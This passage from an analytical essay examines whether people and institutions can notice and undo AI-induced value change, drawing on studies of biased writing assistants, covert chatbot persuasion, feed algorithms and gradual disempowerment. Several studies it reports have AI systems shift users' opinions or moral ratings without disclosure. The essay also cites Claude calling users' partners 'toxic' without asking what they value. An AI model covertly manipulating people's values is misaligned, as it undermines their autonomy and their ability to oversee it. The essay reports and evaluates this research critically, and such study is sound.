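Williams's principle supports only the weak conclusion. Someone can discount the residents' approval without concluding that the AI harmed them. Williams also wrote about people who learn that somebody's power is the "sole reason" they accept a moral claim, whereas residents may have other reasons, such as a job at the chemical plant. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's test as the counterfactual question of whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject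 to force. For an AI, this means asking what residents would have thought without it, so the test is as hard to apply as the inaction baseline.

Aytac argues that the principle also rules out too much. Some citizens may accept a state because its power over other groups is part of their own identity. The state's power has then produced their acceptance without dominating them. Similarly, residents might approve of the AI because they are proud that it made their town richer than its neighbours. A patient's gratitude to a surgeon is also an effect of what the surgeon did, and few people would ignore it for that reason.

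### Approval and objection are not equally informative

Approval is weaker evidence that a change was good if people would also be likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose an investigator initially thinks the AI is equally likely to have changed the residents for better or for worse, and that the residents would approve of a good change 95% of the time.

| Chance that residents would approve of a bad change | If they approve, chance that the change was good | If they object, chance that it was bad |
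|---|---|---|
| 95% (their standard no longer tells good from bad) | 50% | 50% |
| 60% (the AI has partly altered their standard) | 61% | 89% |
| 5% (their standard still works) | 95% | 95% |

The first row is the situation in the argument from within, where the investigator learns nothing by asking the residents. In the second row, their approval is still weak evidence, but an objection is strong evidence because they made it despite the AI pushing them to approve. An investigator who stopped listening to the residents altogether would miss their most useful answers. This assumes nobody else is influencing them. A rival company's assistant, for example, could have taught them to object to a change that did them good.

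### When some values remain untouched

An AI will rarely change all of someone's values at once, and people can use the values it hasn't changed to criticise its influence. Leah could do this if she still hated being misled.

*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) gives a small example. People wrote film reviews with an assistant whose suggestions for their next words were biased for or against the film. Writers noticed the bias when their own opinion differed from it, but those whose opinion closely matched it didn't notice until the researchers told them. One had assumed the suggestions were negative because the system "knew" the film was bad.

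This is encouraging for the early stages of an influence but less so for the later ones. As an AI moves someone's opinion towards its own, the mismatch that could have exposed its bias disappears. One writer became more negative partway through a review, explained "I was convinced", and said the review would have been more positive without the assistant's suggestions. The writer knew which way the suggestions had changed the review and still accepted the result.

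People whose values are intact can also approve every step of a change without noticing where the steps lead. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study isn't strictly causal, and a more neutral assistant might not have the same effect. Still, these writers were in much the same position as Leah, who assessed every argument she heard but never heard the ones her assistant left out.

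Even when two values clash, the clash doesn't show which one to give up. A resident who loves watching children swim but no longer minds a dirty river could start caring about the river again or decide that swimming pools are better.

### People who renounce what others taught them

Former cult members sometimes condemn the groups that shaped them, and the woman in *Allcard v Skinner* tried to recover the property she had given to her sisterhood. These cases show that some people can correct an influence from within, so the strong conclusion is false if it applies to everyone influenced by someone else.

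A defender could answer that most of these people had help. They met outsiders, read something the group had forbidden, or left for some other reason and only later rejected what it had taught them. The sisterhood seems to have understood this, since it forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. If everyone in town uses the same AI, a resident will meet fewer people outside its influence.

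Such cases are also weak evidence of how often correction succeeds, because people who never renounce their new values don't describe escaping them. And a person who renounces a belief may just have come under a different influence, as Leah's church would probably say about her.

### If every cause discredited its values

An outside cause also isn't enough to make a person's values suspect. Evolution gave most people their love for their children, and parents and schools taught them many of their other values. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit nearly all values, including those the town would use to condemn the AI.

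A *debunking argument* undermines a belief by pointing to its origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the process that produced it had nothing to do with where baobabs grow.

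Evolutionary debunking arguments have the same structure. They combine the causal claim that natural selection shaped our values with the claim that natural selection doesn't track moral truth. Some apply only to certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. Sharon Street applies her argument to all moral values, because she sees no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Dale and Saad consider such global arguments the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to let it overturn so much of what we believe. They also note that some philosophers reject evolutionary debunking because it would undermine many other beliefs.

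Defenders of the argument from within can avoid this by making a narrower claim, that an outside cause discredits a value if it would have produced that value whether or not the value was a good one. Suppose the town's news feed showed whatever kept people scrolling, and this happened to make them indifferent to the river. The feed would have had this effect however much the river mattered. By contrast, a biologist who warned residents about the waste would not have warned them if the waste had been harmless.

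This answer works better for upbringing than for evolution. Parents usually teach children things partly because they think those things are good, and children also hear from teachers and friends who disagree. Natural selection is more like the news feed, so a defender of this answer may have to accept that evolved values are unproven too. The town at least has records of what its residents cared about before the AI, whereas nobody can consult people from before evolution. But this difference doesn't show that the residents' earlier values were better justified.

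The comparison with the pill also assumes that values can be right or wrong as a belief about baobabs can. Street uses her argument to support *constructivism*, the view that moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to people's actual moral views. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Showing that the rules of etiquette came from our attitudes doesn't debunk them, because our attitudes make them the rules. If morality works like this, an AI that changed everyone's attitudes may also have changed what is right, and the residents would not be overlooking any fact about the river. A constructivist could still object to how the AI changed them, or choose a procedure that starts from their earlier attitudes.

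Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show people what to value instead. Someone who learns that a pill caused their belief about where baobabs grow can look up the answer. Residents who learn that a news feed made them indifferent have a reason to doubt their new view, but not yet a reason to go back to the old one.

### Attack may be easier than defence

So far, people have had untouched values to fall back on and outsiders to talk to. These may not be enough against more capable AI systems. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that manipulating someone is a fairly simple optimisation problem because success is easy to measure. An AI can check whether the target has adopted the intended values or started to act on them, and learn from the result. An AI that defends people would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information and discussion, and it is unclear how anyone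 could teach it to do so. Cutting people off from all outside contact would protect them, but it would also stop them from developing morally.

Wei Dai thinks that an AI could also corrupt people's values without meaning to. For example, it might produce an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument at a user's request. People have some protection because their intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and they feel confused when the two disagree. Wei Dai accepts that this may often be enough against human manipulators, but doubts that it would hold against much stronger optimisation. Intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other.

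The asymmetry seems real, but it has limits. A manipulator can easily check on the same day whether someone's view has changed, but has to wait years to find out whether the change will last. Some defences, such as Kanwal and Tran's influence budget, also work without distinguishing good influence from bad, because they limit both. Defenders can measure a shift in people's values as easily as attackers can, but they have no measure of whether the shift was manipulation. A defence based on the size of the shift alone will therefore also block some good teaching.

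### What it takes to correct a bias

Psychologists have long studied how people try to remove unwanted influences from their own judgments. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person needs in order to succeed. Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, summarise their list, which applies to the river town as follows:

| Requirement | What a resident would need |
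|---|---|
| Awareness | To know that the AI affected how they see the river |
| Motivation | To want to undo the effect |
| Direction and size | To know that it lowered their concern, and by how much |
| Control | To be able to adjust their view, with enough mental resources to do so |

People usually want to correct a bias once they learn of it. If they find that a job applicant's looks affected their assessment, for example, they will usually want to revise it because they already wanted to choose the best applicant. But an AI that changes people's values can also remove their wish to change back, so they could know exactly how the AI affected them and be glad that it did.

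Knowing the size of the effect also matters, because people who try to correct a bias often correct by the wrong amount. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke report that making people aware of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes did nothing. In the studies they describe, people who had kindness in mind tended to rate a stranger as kinder than usual, but when they realised that something arbitrary had put the idea there, they rated the stranger as less kind than usual. Other researchers have since failed to replicate some well-known priming effects, so this example may not be reliable. Still, anyone who has to guess the size of an effect can correct too little or too much. A resident whose support for the plant is at 8, and would have been at 5 without the AI, could aim for 5 and end up at 7 or 3.

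Trying harder to be fair can make things worse. Kenyon and Beaulac review evidence that people who know about a bias often believe they aren't currently showing it. The bias can also affect how they answer the question "Am I being fair?", and asking it may leave them more confident that they have dealt with the bias. The most effective remedy in the studies was to consider specific alternatives and what would have had to happen to bring them about. People rarely do this well without guidance, so Kenyon and Beaulac recommend also changing the situations and procedures in which people decide. For the town, this might mean a council rule that someone must argue for the river before every vote on the plant. The council would have to keep the rule even after its members had stopped seeing the point of it.

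### A writing assistant with opinions

Experiments with AI writing assistants have tested whether people notice and correct this kind of influence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side affected what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

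*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

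People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. The shift was larger than the effect of reading the list of arguments, so the arguments alone probably don't explain all of it, though people may have paid more attention to arguments that appeared while they were writing.

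In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

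Most participants were unaware of the influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most also disagreed that the assistant had affected their thinking.

In Wilson and Brekke's terms, people who are warned about a bias become aware of it, but they may still lack the motivation to change back or not know how far to change. The people who learned about the bias afterwards are the closest match for the river town, because they had to correct a change that had already happened. On average, they did not correct it. This is good evidence that telling people about an influence may not be enough to undo it.

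The warnings' failure to remove the effect is weaker evidence that people cannot correct such an influence. Some participants may have reconsidered and decided that the assistant's arguments were right. For instance, one suggestion was that the death penalty violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, a reason someone could accept on reflection. The first experiment compared the assistant with a plain list of arguments, and the second tested the warnings, so the published summaries don't show whether the warnings failed to remove the effect of good arguments or of something else.

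The experiments also measured only short-term changes in opinions on policy, which depend on factual beliefs as well as values. The half-point shift is an eighth of the scale's range. That could decide a close referendum, but it is much smaller than the change in converted Bob and leaves most of a person's outlook intact. The researchers don't know what caused the shift. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments freshest in mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work.

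### Value distortion in real conversations

In everyday use, nobody assigns people to a biased assistant, and people often ask an assistant for its opinion. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a study of how often AI assistants could distort people's values, beliefs and actions. It covered about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They define a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values, meaning deeper guiding principles rather than passing preferences. A conversation seldom reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. They counted a conversation as having this potential if the user handed moral judgments over to the AI. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask Claude whether they are a good person. In a severe case, a user might say they trust only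 Claude's ethical guidance.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for value distortion | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | 1 in 2,100 |

Severe cases are therefore rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of them daily. Users almost always asked for the moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disagreed with the answers. They often asked Claude to judge someone else's character, and it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking users what they valued in a relationship.

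These figures are rough. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to classify the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can confuse a moderate case with a severe one. People can also ask for a moral opinion without giving up their own. They ask priests and friends similar questions, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself.

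The researchers also looked for *actualised* distortion, meaning signs that the harm had occurred. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for values. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me". These users corrected themselves from within, by their own standards. But they were disowning an action, and their values may never have changed. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

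Users' ratings follow the same pattern. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distortion and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave a thumbs-up less often than usual when there were signs that their value judgments or actions had become distorted.

That last result follows partly from the method, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people eventually notice when an AI has distorted their values. The researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. Someone who was pleased with their changed values would have left no such sign. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they realise it, and that finding no distortion of values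 in the main sample doesn't show that there was none.

Defining a judgment as distorted only if it conflicts with the person's own values makes the most thorough changes even harder to detect. If an AI changed those values as well, the person's judgments would match them again and would no longer count as distorted. To identify people affected in this way, researchers would need to know what they valued before they first used the AI, which a single conversation is unlikely to reveal.

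## Whether removing the influence brings the earlier values back

Even if the river town's residents can't reason their way out of the AI's influence, it might fade if the town switched the system off and waited. If their old concern for the river came back, they could judge the pollution by standards the AI no longer affected, and nobody would have to reconstruct their earlier values or find an outsider. They might even judge better than they would have in the year before the plant opened, because they would remember what it was like not to care.

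If the judge's earlier concern doesn't come back after the AI is switched off, the shutdown has only prevented further change. The town still has a corrupted judge, and someone has to decide what else to do.

### Decay, persistence and self-reinforcement

Let g_t be the gap, in month t, between the residents' average support for the chemical plant and what it would have been without the AI. A simple model of how the gap develops is

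g_{t+1} = r · g_t + u

where u is what the AI adds each month and r is the share of the gap that carries over to the next month. Forgetting lowers r. Anything the changed residents do that keeps the change going, such as reading different newspapers or making new friends, raises it. Switching off the AI sets u to 0, and r determines what happens next.

Suppose that support is at 8 and would have been at 5 without the AI, so the gap is 3.

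| Value of r | Gap at switch-off | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (decay) | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 (persistence) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.03 (self-reinforcement) | 3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

While the AI is running, no one can tell from a steady gap which row applies. If r is 0.8, the AI can hold the gap at 3 by adding 0.6 points a month, but if r is 1, the gap stays at 3 even if the AI adds nothing. To tell these cases apart, someone has to switch the system off, or at least study people who stopped using a similar one.

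### Switching a feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large experiment, conducted on 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Users could then choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

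This amounted to two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who left it on. The effects, in percentage points, were these:

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
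| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching on were all statistically significant, but switching off had no statistically significant effects. The switching-off comparison included about 3,760 people, three times as many as the switching-on comparison, so it would very probably have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

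Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whereas people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. The researchers also recorded what some participants would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the seven weeks. That feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had left it off. Turning the algorithm off again would therefore not have restored their old feed. In the model's terms, u would have dropped to 0, but the new accounts would have kept r high.

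Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university, the University of St. Gallen, suggests that such identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues. So the experiment is evidence about opinions on current issues, which are easier to change than the values a town would use to judge its river.

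The asymmetry also has a weakness as evidence of persistence, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on and those who switched it off were separate groups who had chosen different feeds. Those who had stayed with the default algorithmic feed may never have been very susceptible to it, in which case switching it off had no effect to reverse. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained, but they accept that the groups may differ in traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The claim in a Nature Asia press summary (2026) that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed" goes further than the design allows.

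The averages fit the persistence explanation, in which the algorithm changed people's priorities within weeks and the change lasted. Scores for Republican priorities were about 38% among people who stayed on the chronological feed and 42.5% among those who switched to the algorithm. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, they were 43% to 44%, whichever feed they used during the experiment. This pattern could also reflect who had chosen which feed beforehand. A stronger test would give a random group of chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks, switch them back, and follow them for a year alongside users who never had it.

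### Leaving the platform altogether

Leaving a platform should do more to bring earlier views back than turning off its algorithm, because someone who only turns off the algorithm still sees the accounts they found through it.

The first large test gave some support to this. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Political polarisation fell, and people reported greater well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment, although they were free to return. But they knew less about the news, so polarisation may have fallen because they heard less about politics, rather than because they recovered the views they would have had if Facebook had never existed.

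A larger experiment around the 2020 election didn't repeat the result. PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election* reports that deactivating Facebook or Instagram had no significant effect on polarisation. Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both experiments, points out in an article on the news site Nordot that six weeks off the platforms doesn't show what the world would have been like without them. The null result could mean that the platforms never polarised anyone, or that they did so years ago and the effect lasted. *Deactivation Experiment*, a study of WhatsApp before Brazil's 2022 election, found that when people were exposed to less possible misinformation, they remembered fewer false rumours, but their polarisation and the accuracy of their beliefs didn't change significantly.

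Removing a platform can also have effects of its own. *The partisan effects of social media bans* examines Brazil's national ban on X in 2024. Conservative users who opposed the government were more likely to get around the ban, so right-leaning news became much more prominent on the platform. The partisan divide persisted after the ban ended. If the river town banned its AI, the residents who kept using it in secret might be the ones who liked what it had done most.

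Removing the sources that an influence has left behind looks more promising. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports experiments in which researchers paid Twitter users to unfollow extremely partisan accounts. The users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. An algorithm had not necessarily led these users to the influencers, but the experiments show that unfollowing accounts can improve feelings towards the other party even though changing a feed setting may not.

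### Moral ratings two weeks after a chatbot

The studies of social media measured political attitudes, while Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each event, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the events again.

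The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The average ratings were as follows:

| Condition | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
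| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and even grew. The third ratings were slightly further from the starting point than the second, but the difference wasn't significant in either direction. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders. The size of any effect is uncertain because the study had so few participants, with only 26 in the strictness condition.

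A more serious problem is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to average the next time. The researchers chose events that people in a pilot study had rated between 4.5 and 5 on average. Someone who gives such an event an 8 may have been in a harsh mood that day, and will probably rate it lower two weeks later even without a chatbot's influence. Because the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, regression to the mean would look like successful persuasion. The neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because it combines high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up, and the two largely cancel.

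To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the neutral condition into events that people had first rated above 5 and below 5. Right after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had argued against had changed, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence of lasting persuasion. But an effect is the difference between people who were influenced and comparable people who weren't, and that difference shrank over the two weeks.

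How much of it remained is unclear, because the researchers didn't report a test comparing the change from first to last rating with the same change in the matching half of the neutral condition. If ratings of 7.5 fell to 7.0 after neutral conversations and to 6.8 after persuasive ones, for example, the chatbot's lasting effect would be 0.2 points, not 0.7. A future study could avoid the problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random, whatever the first rating. The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot can move moral judgments in either direction within five minutes, but only weak evidence about whether they return.

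### How fast persuasion fades

Other studies compared people an AI had influenced with a control group, both immediately and later. Most of them found substantial fading.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds on a political issue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran similar conversations with AI systems and with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and later resurveyed 2,782 participants. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute conversation with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated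 Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI led people through reflection meant to make them more aware that they might be wrong.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | Less than half |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 2 weeks | About all of it |
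| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, most of the change had disappeared without anyone trying to correct it. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up, and the AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

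The last two rows also suggest that the gap doesn't shrink at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect remains after one month and the same share carries over each month, only 1% will remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found is far more than that. The figures come from different studies with different models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a curve with two parts:

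g_t = g_0 · (p + (1 − p) · r^t)

Here p is the share of the original gap that stays, and the rest decays. With p = 0.14 and r = 0.3, 40% of the gap remains after one month, 16% after three and 14% after ten. A resident whom the AI had moved by 3 points would lose most of that change within three months and keep about 0.4 points. The resident might still accept the remaining change after thinking it over, or might never have reconsidered it.

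These studies tested a single conversation, or a few, on one topic. A system that people use every day can renew its influence before the effect fades. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 US voters who used a custom-built chatbot for their ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after one openly persuasive conversation.

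Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of those in the covert group never heard the chatbot mention it. Fading may also have played a part. The effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for such a conversation in the last day before the final survey, and 0.059 when the researchers widened the window to a week. They warn that these groups may differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the influence built up over time, which is evidence against self-reinforcement, at least at this low dose. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure durability four weeks later but dropped the survey because the effect was so small. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot that favoured social media moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained after three weeks.

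Opinions can also recover without people becoming better judges. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who used a chatbot over four weeks to help tell true information from false. The chatbot corrected their mistakes while they were using it, but when they judged new items alone later in the same session, their accuracy declined from week to week. They partly recovered between sessions but developed no lasting skill. Residents who switched off their assistants might similarly need time to get used to assessing the river's condition themselves.

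### What the town should do after switching off

If the influence decays, the main remedy is to wait. With a gap of 3 and r at 0.8, after nine months residents would be within half a point of where they would have been without the influence. Until then, the council could postpone any vote on the plant and forbid irreversible steps, such as building over the riverbed. Waiting works only if nothing else renews the influence. If residents replace the banned assistant with another trained on much the same data, u may not fall to 0.

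Decay doesn't show that the change was bad, however, because the effects of good teaching fade too. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor was better than a textbook at correcting misconceptions, but much of its advantage had disappeared two months later, and the return of those misconceptions was not a repair. If residents' concern for the river comes back, they can judge the AI by a standard it has influenced less, but they may still decide that they were right to care less.

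If the influence persists, the town has to find out what sustains it. Residents may be getting their news from sources the AI recommended, and unfollowing those sources could reduce the influence more than switching off the AI. But someone has to pick which sources to remove, and the residents chose to follow them. If they kept their new views because they had found better reasons, removing the sources would be a new manipulation. So the influence lasting is no better evidence of corruption than its fading would be. The long campaign to bring back GPT-4o could likewise reflect a lasting attachment or a lasting need.

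If the change in values reinforced itself, it would grow the longer correction was delayed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes one way this might happen: users engage with posts that fit their politics, the algorithm shows them more of these posts, and they become more partisan. Switching off the algorithm would break that loop, but a similar one could continue among people if residents who care less about the river befriend others who care even less. With r at 1.03, a one-off correction that cut the gap from 3 to 1 would not be enough, because the gap would grow again to about 1.4 after a year. Lowering r to 0.9, for instance by bringing residents back into regular contact with people who fish, would reduce the original gap of 3 to about 0.8 over the same period.

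None of these studies clearly shows an effect that grew after the influence stopped, but none followed people who had relied on one system for years. The town could learn more by switching the AI off first in a few randomly chosen neighbourhoods and surveying residents there and elsewhere every month. If support for the plant fell in those neighbourhoods compared with the ones that still had the AI, at least part of the influence would be fading. If it didn't, the influence might have persisted, or the AI might never have changed those residents much.

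## When the altered judge is an institution

If the river town switches off its AI, some residents may come to care about the river again. The authority that sets the town's pollution limits may not recover this way, because the inspectors who cared may have retired. Courts, regulators, newspapers and universities judge the effects of AI systems on behalf of everyone else, and their judgment can change even if nobody working there changes their mind.

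### How institutions differ from people as judges

In some ways an institution is easier to correct than a person. It keeps written rules and records, so nobody has to rely on memory to see what has changed. New staff may bring views the old staff didn't have. Outside bodies can also step in, as when a court overturns the institution's decisions or a newspaper reports its mistakes.

But the staff of an institution also train their own successors. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) distinguishes organisations, such as courts and hospitals, from the shared and often unspoken norms that guide the people who work in them. Newcomers learn these norms by working alongside people who already follow them. A written rule can therefore stay in force after the staff have lost the understanding needed to apply it. The river authority might still forbid "serious harm to fish" long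 after the last inspector who knew what counted as serious has left.

Suppose the authority has 20 inspectors. The two longest-serving retire each year, and their replacements learn to assess damage by editing the AI's draft reports. After six years, 12 of the 20 have trained this way and can outvote the rest. The authority now judges the river by the AI's standard, although no inspector has changed their mind.

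Institutions also change for good reasons, so restoring an institution's original purpose isn't always a repair. Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes, a US charity that was founded to defeat polio and began working on birth defects after the vaccine succeeded.

### Taking over the work of judging

The AI only had to do the work through which the inspectors used to form their judgments, and didn't have to persuade any of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen across whole societies. In their account, governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because these systems depend on people's work. A state needs its citizens' taxes, and it needs officials, judges and soldiers, who can use their discretion or refuse an order. If AI systems produce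 the wealth and do these jobs, a government can neglect its citizens with less harm to itself, and fewer people are in a position to refuse its orders.

The same could happen to the law. AI systems might draft statutes, interpret them and decide cases, until the law became too complex for people to use without AI. Elections and oversight boards could continue, but board members might need further AI systems to understand what they were overseeing.

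Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions can't be relied on to correct the others, because the influence one institution has over another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. An institution can also weaken itself by making up for another's failure. If a state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, its citizens come to depend on it while it depends less on their taxes. Every institution also has similar reasons to adopt AI, so a court, a regulator and a newspaper may all change at once. Their reports on one another would then no longer be independent.

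The evidence for this is mostly historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they need less tax from them. This supports the claim about taxes better than the claim about judgment, and Norway has remained a stable democracy with large oil revenues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, AI might never completely replace soldiers or judges. But the river authority case requires only software that drafts acceptable reports, and a stall would not bring back the retired inspectors.

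Hartzog and Silbey, who are law professors, look more closely at what happens inside an organisation. They argue that AI damages institutions through three mechanisms:

- **Expertise.** When staff hand tasks to AI, they lose practice, and the organisation loses the occasions on which one employee passes on know-how to the next.
- **Decisions.** Choices that officials used to argue about become settings in a system, which its developers choose. Staff then have fewer chances to question a rule, bend it in an unusual case or refuse to apply it.
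- **Isolation.** People who consult a machine instead of one another get less practice at handling disagreement, which an institution needs in order to change.

They cite a survey in which 50% of people who received poor AI-generated work from a colleague found that colleague less capable, and 42% found them less trustworthy. They also cite a report that the US Food and Drug Administration's AI assistant invents studies, and a Dutch system that falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. These examples show that AI can harm an institution's work, but none of them compares an institution that adopted AI with a similar one that didn't. The Dutch case also shows that rival bodies can check an institution, since journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal and the government resigned over it in 2021.

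Hartzog and Silbey think AI will damage institutions even when people use it as intended. The main objection is that the damage depends on how an institution uses AI. Hartzog and Silbey cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who suggests that computer models could help policymakers compare more options. They also cite Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who argue that AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent if particular people stay accountable and staff can check that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey answer that pressure to save time and money will wear down these safeguards.

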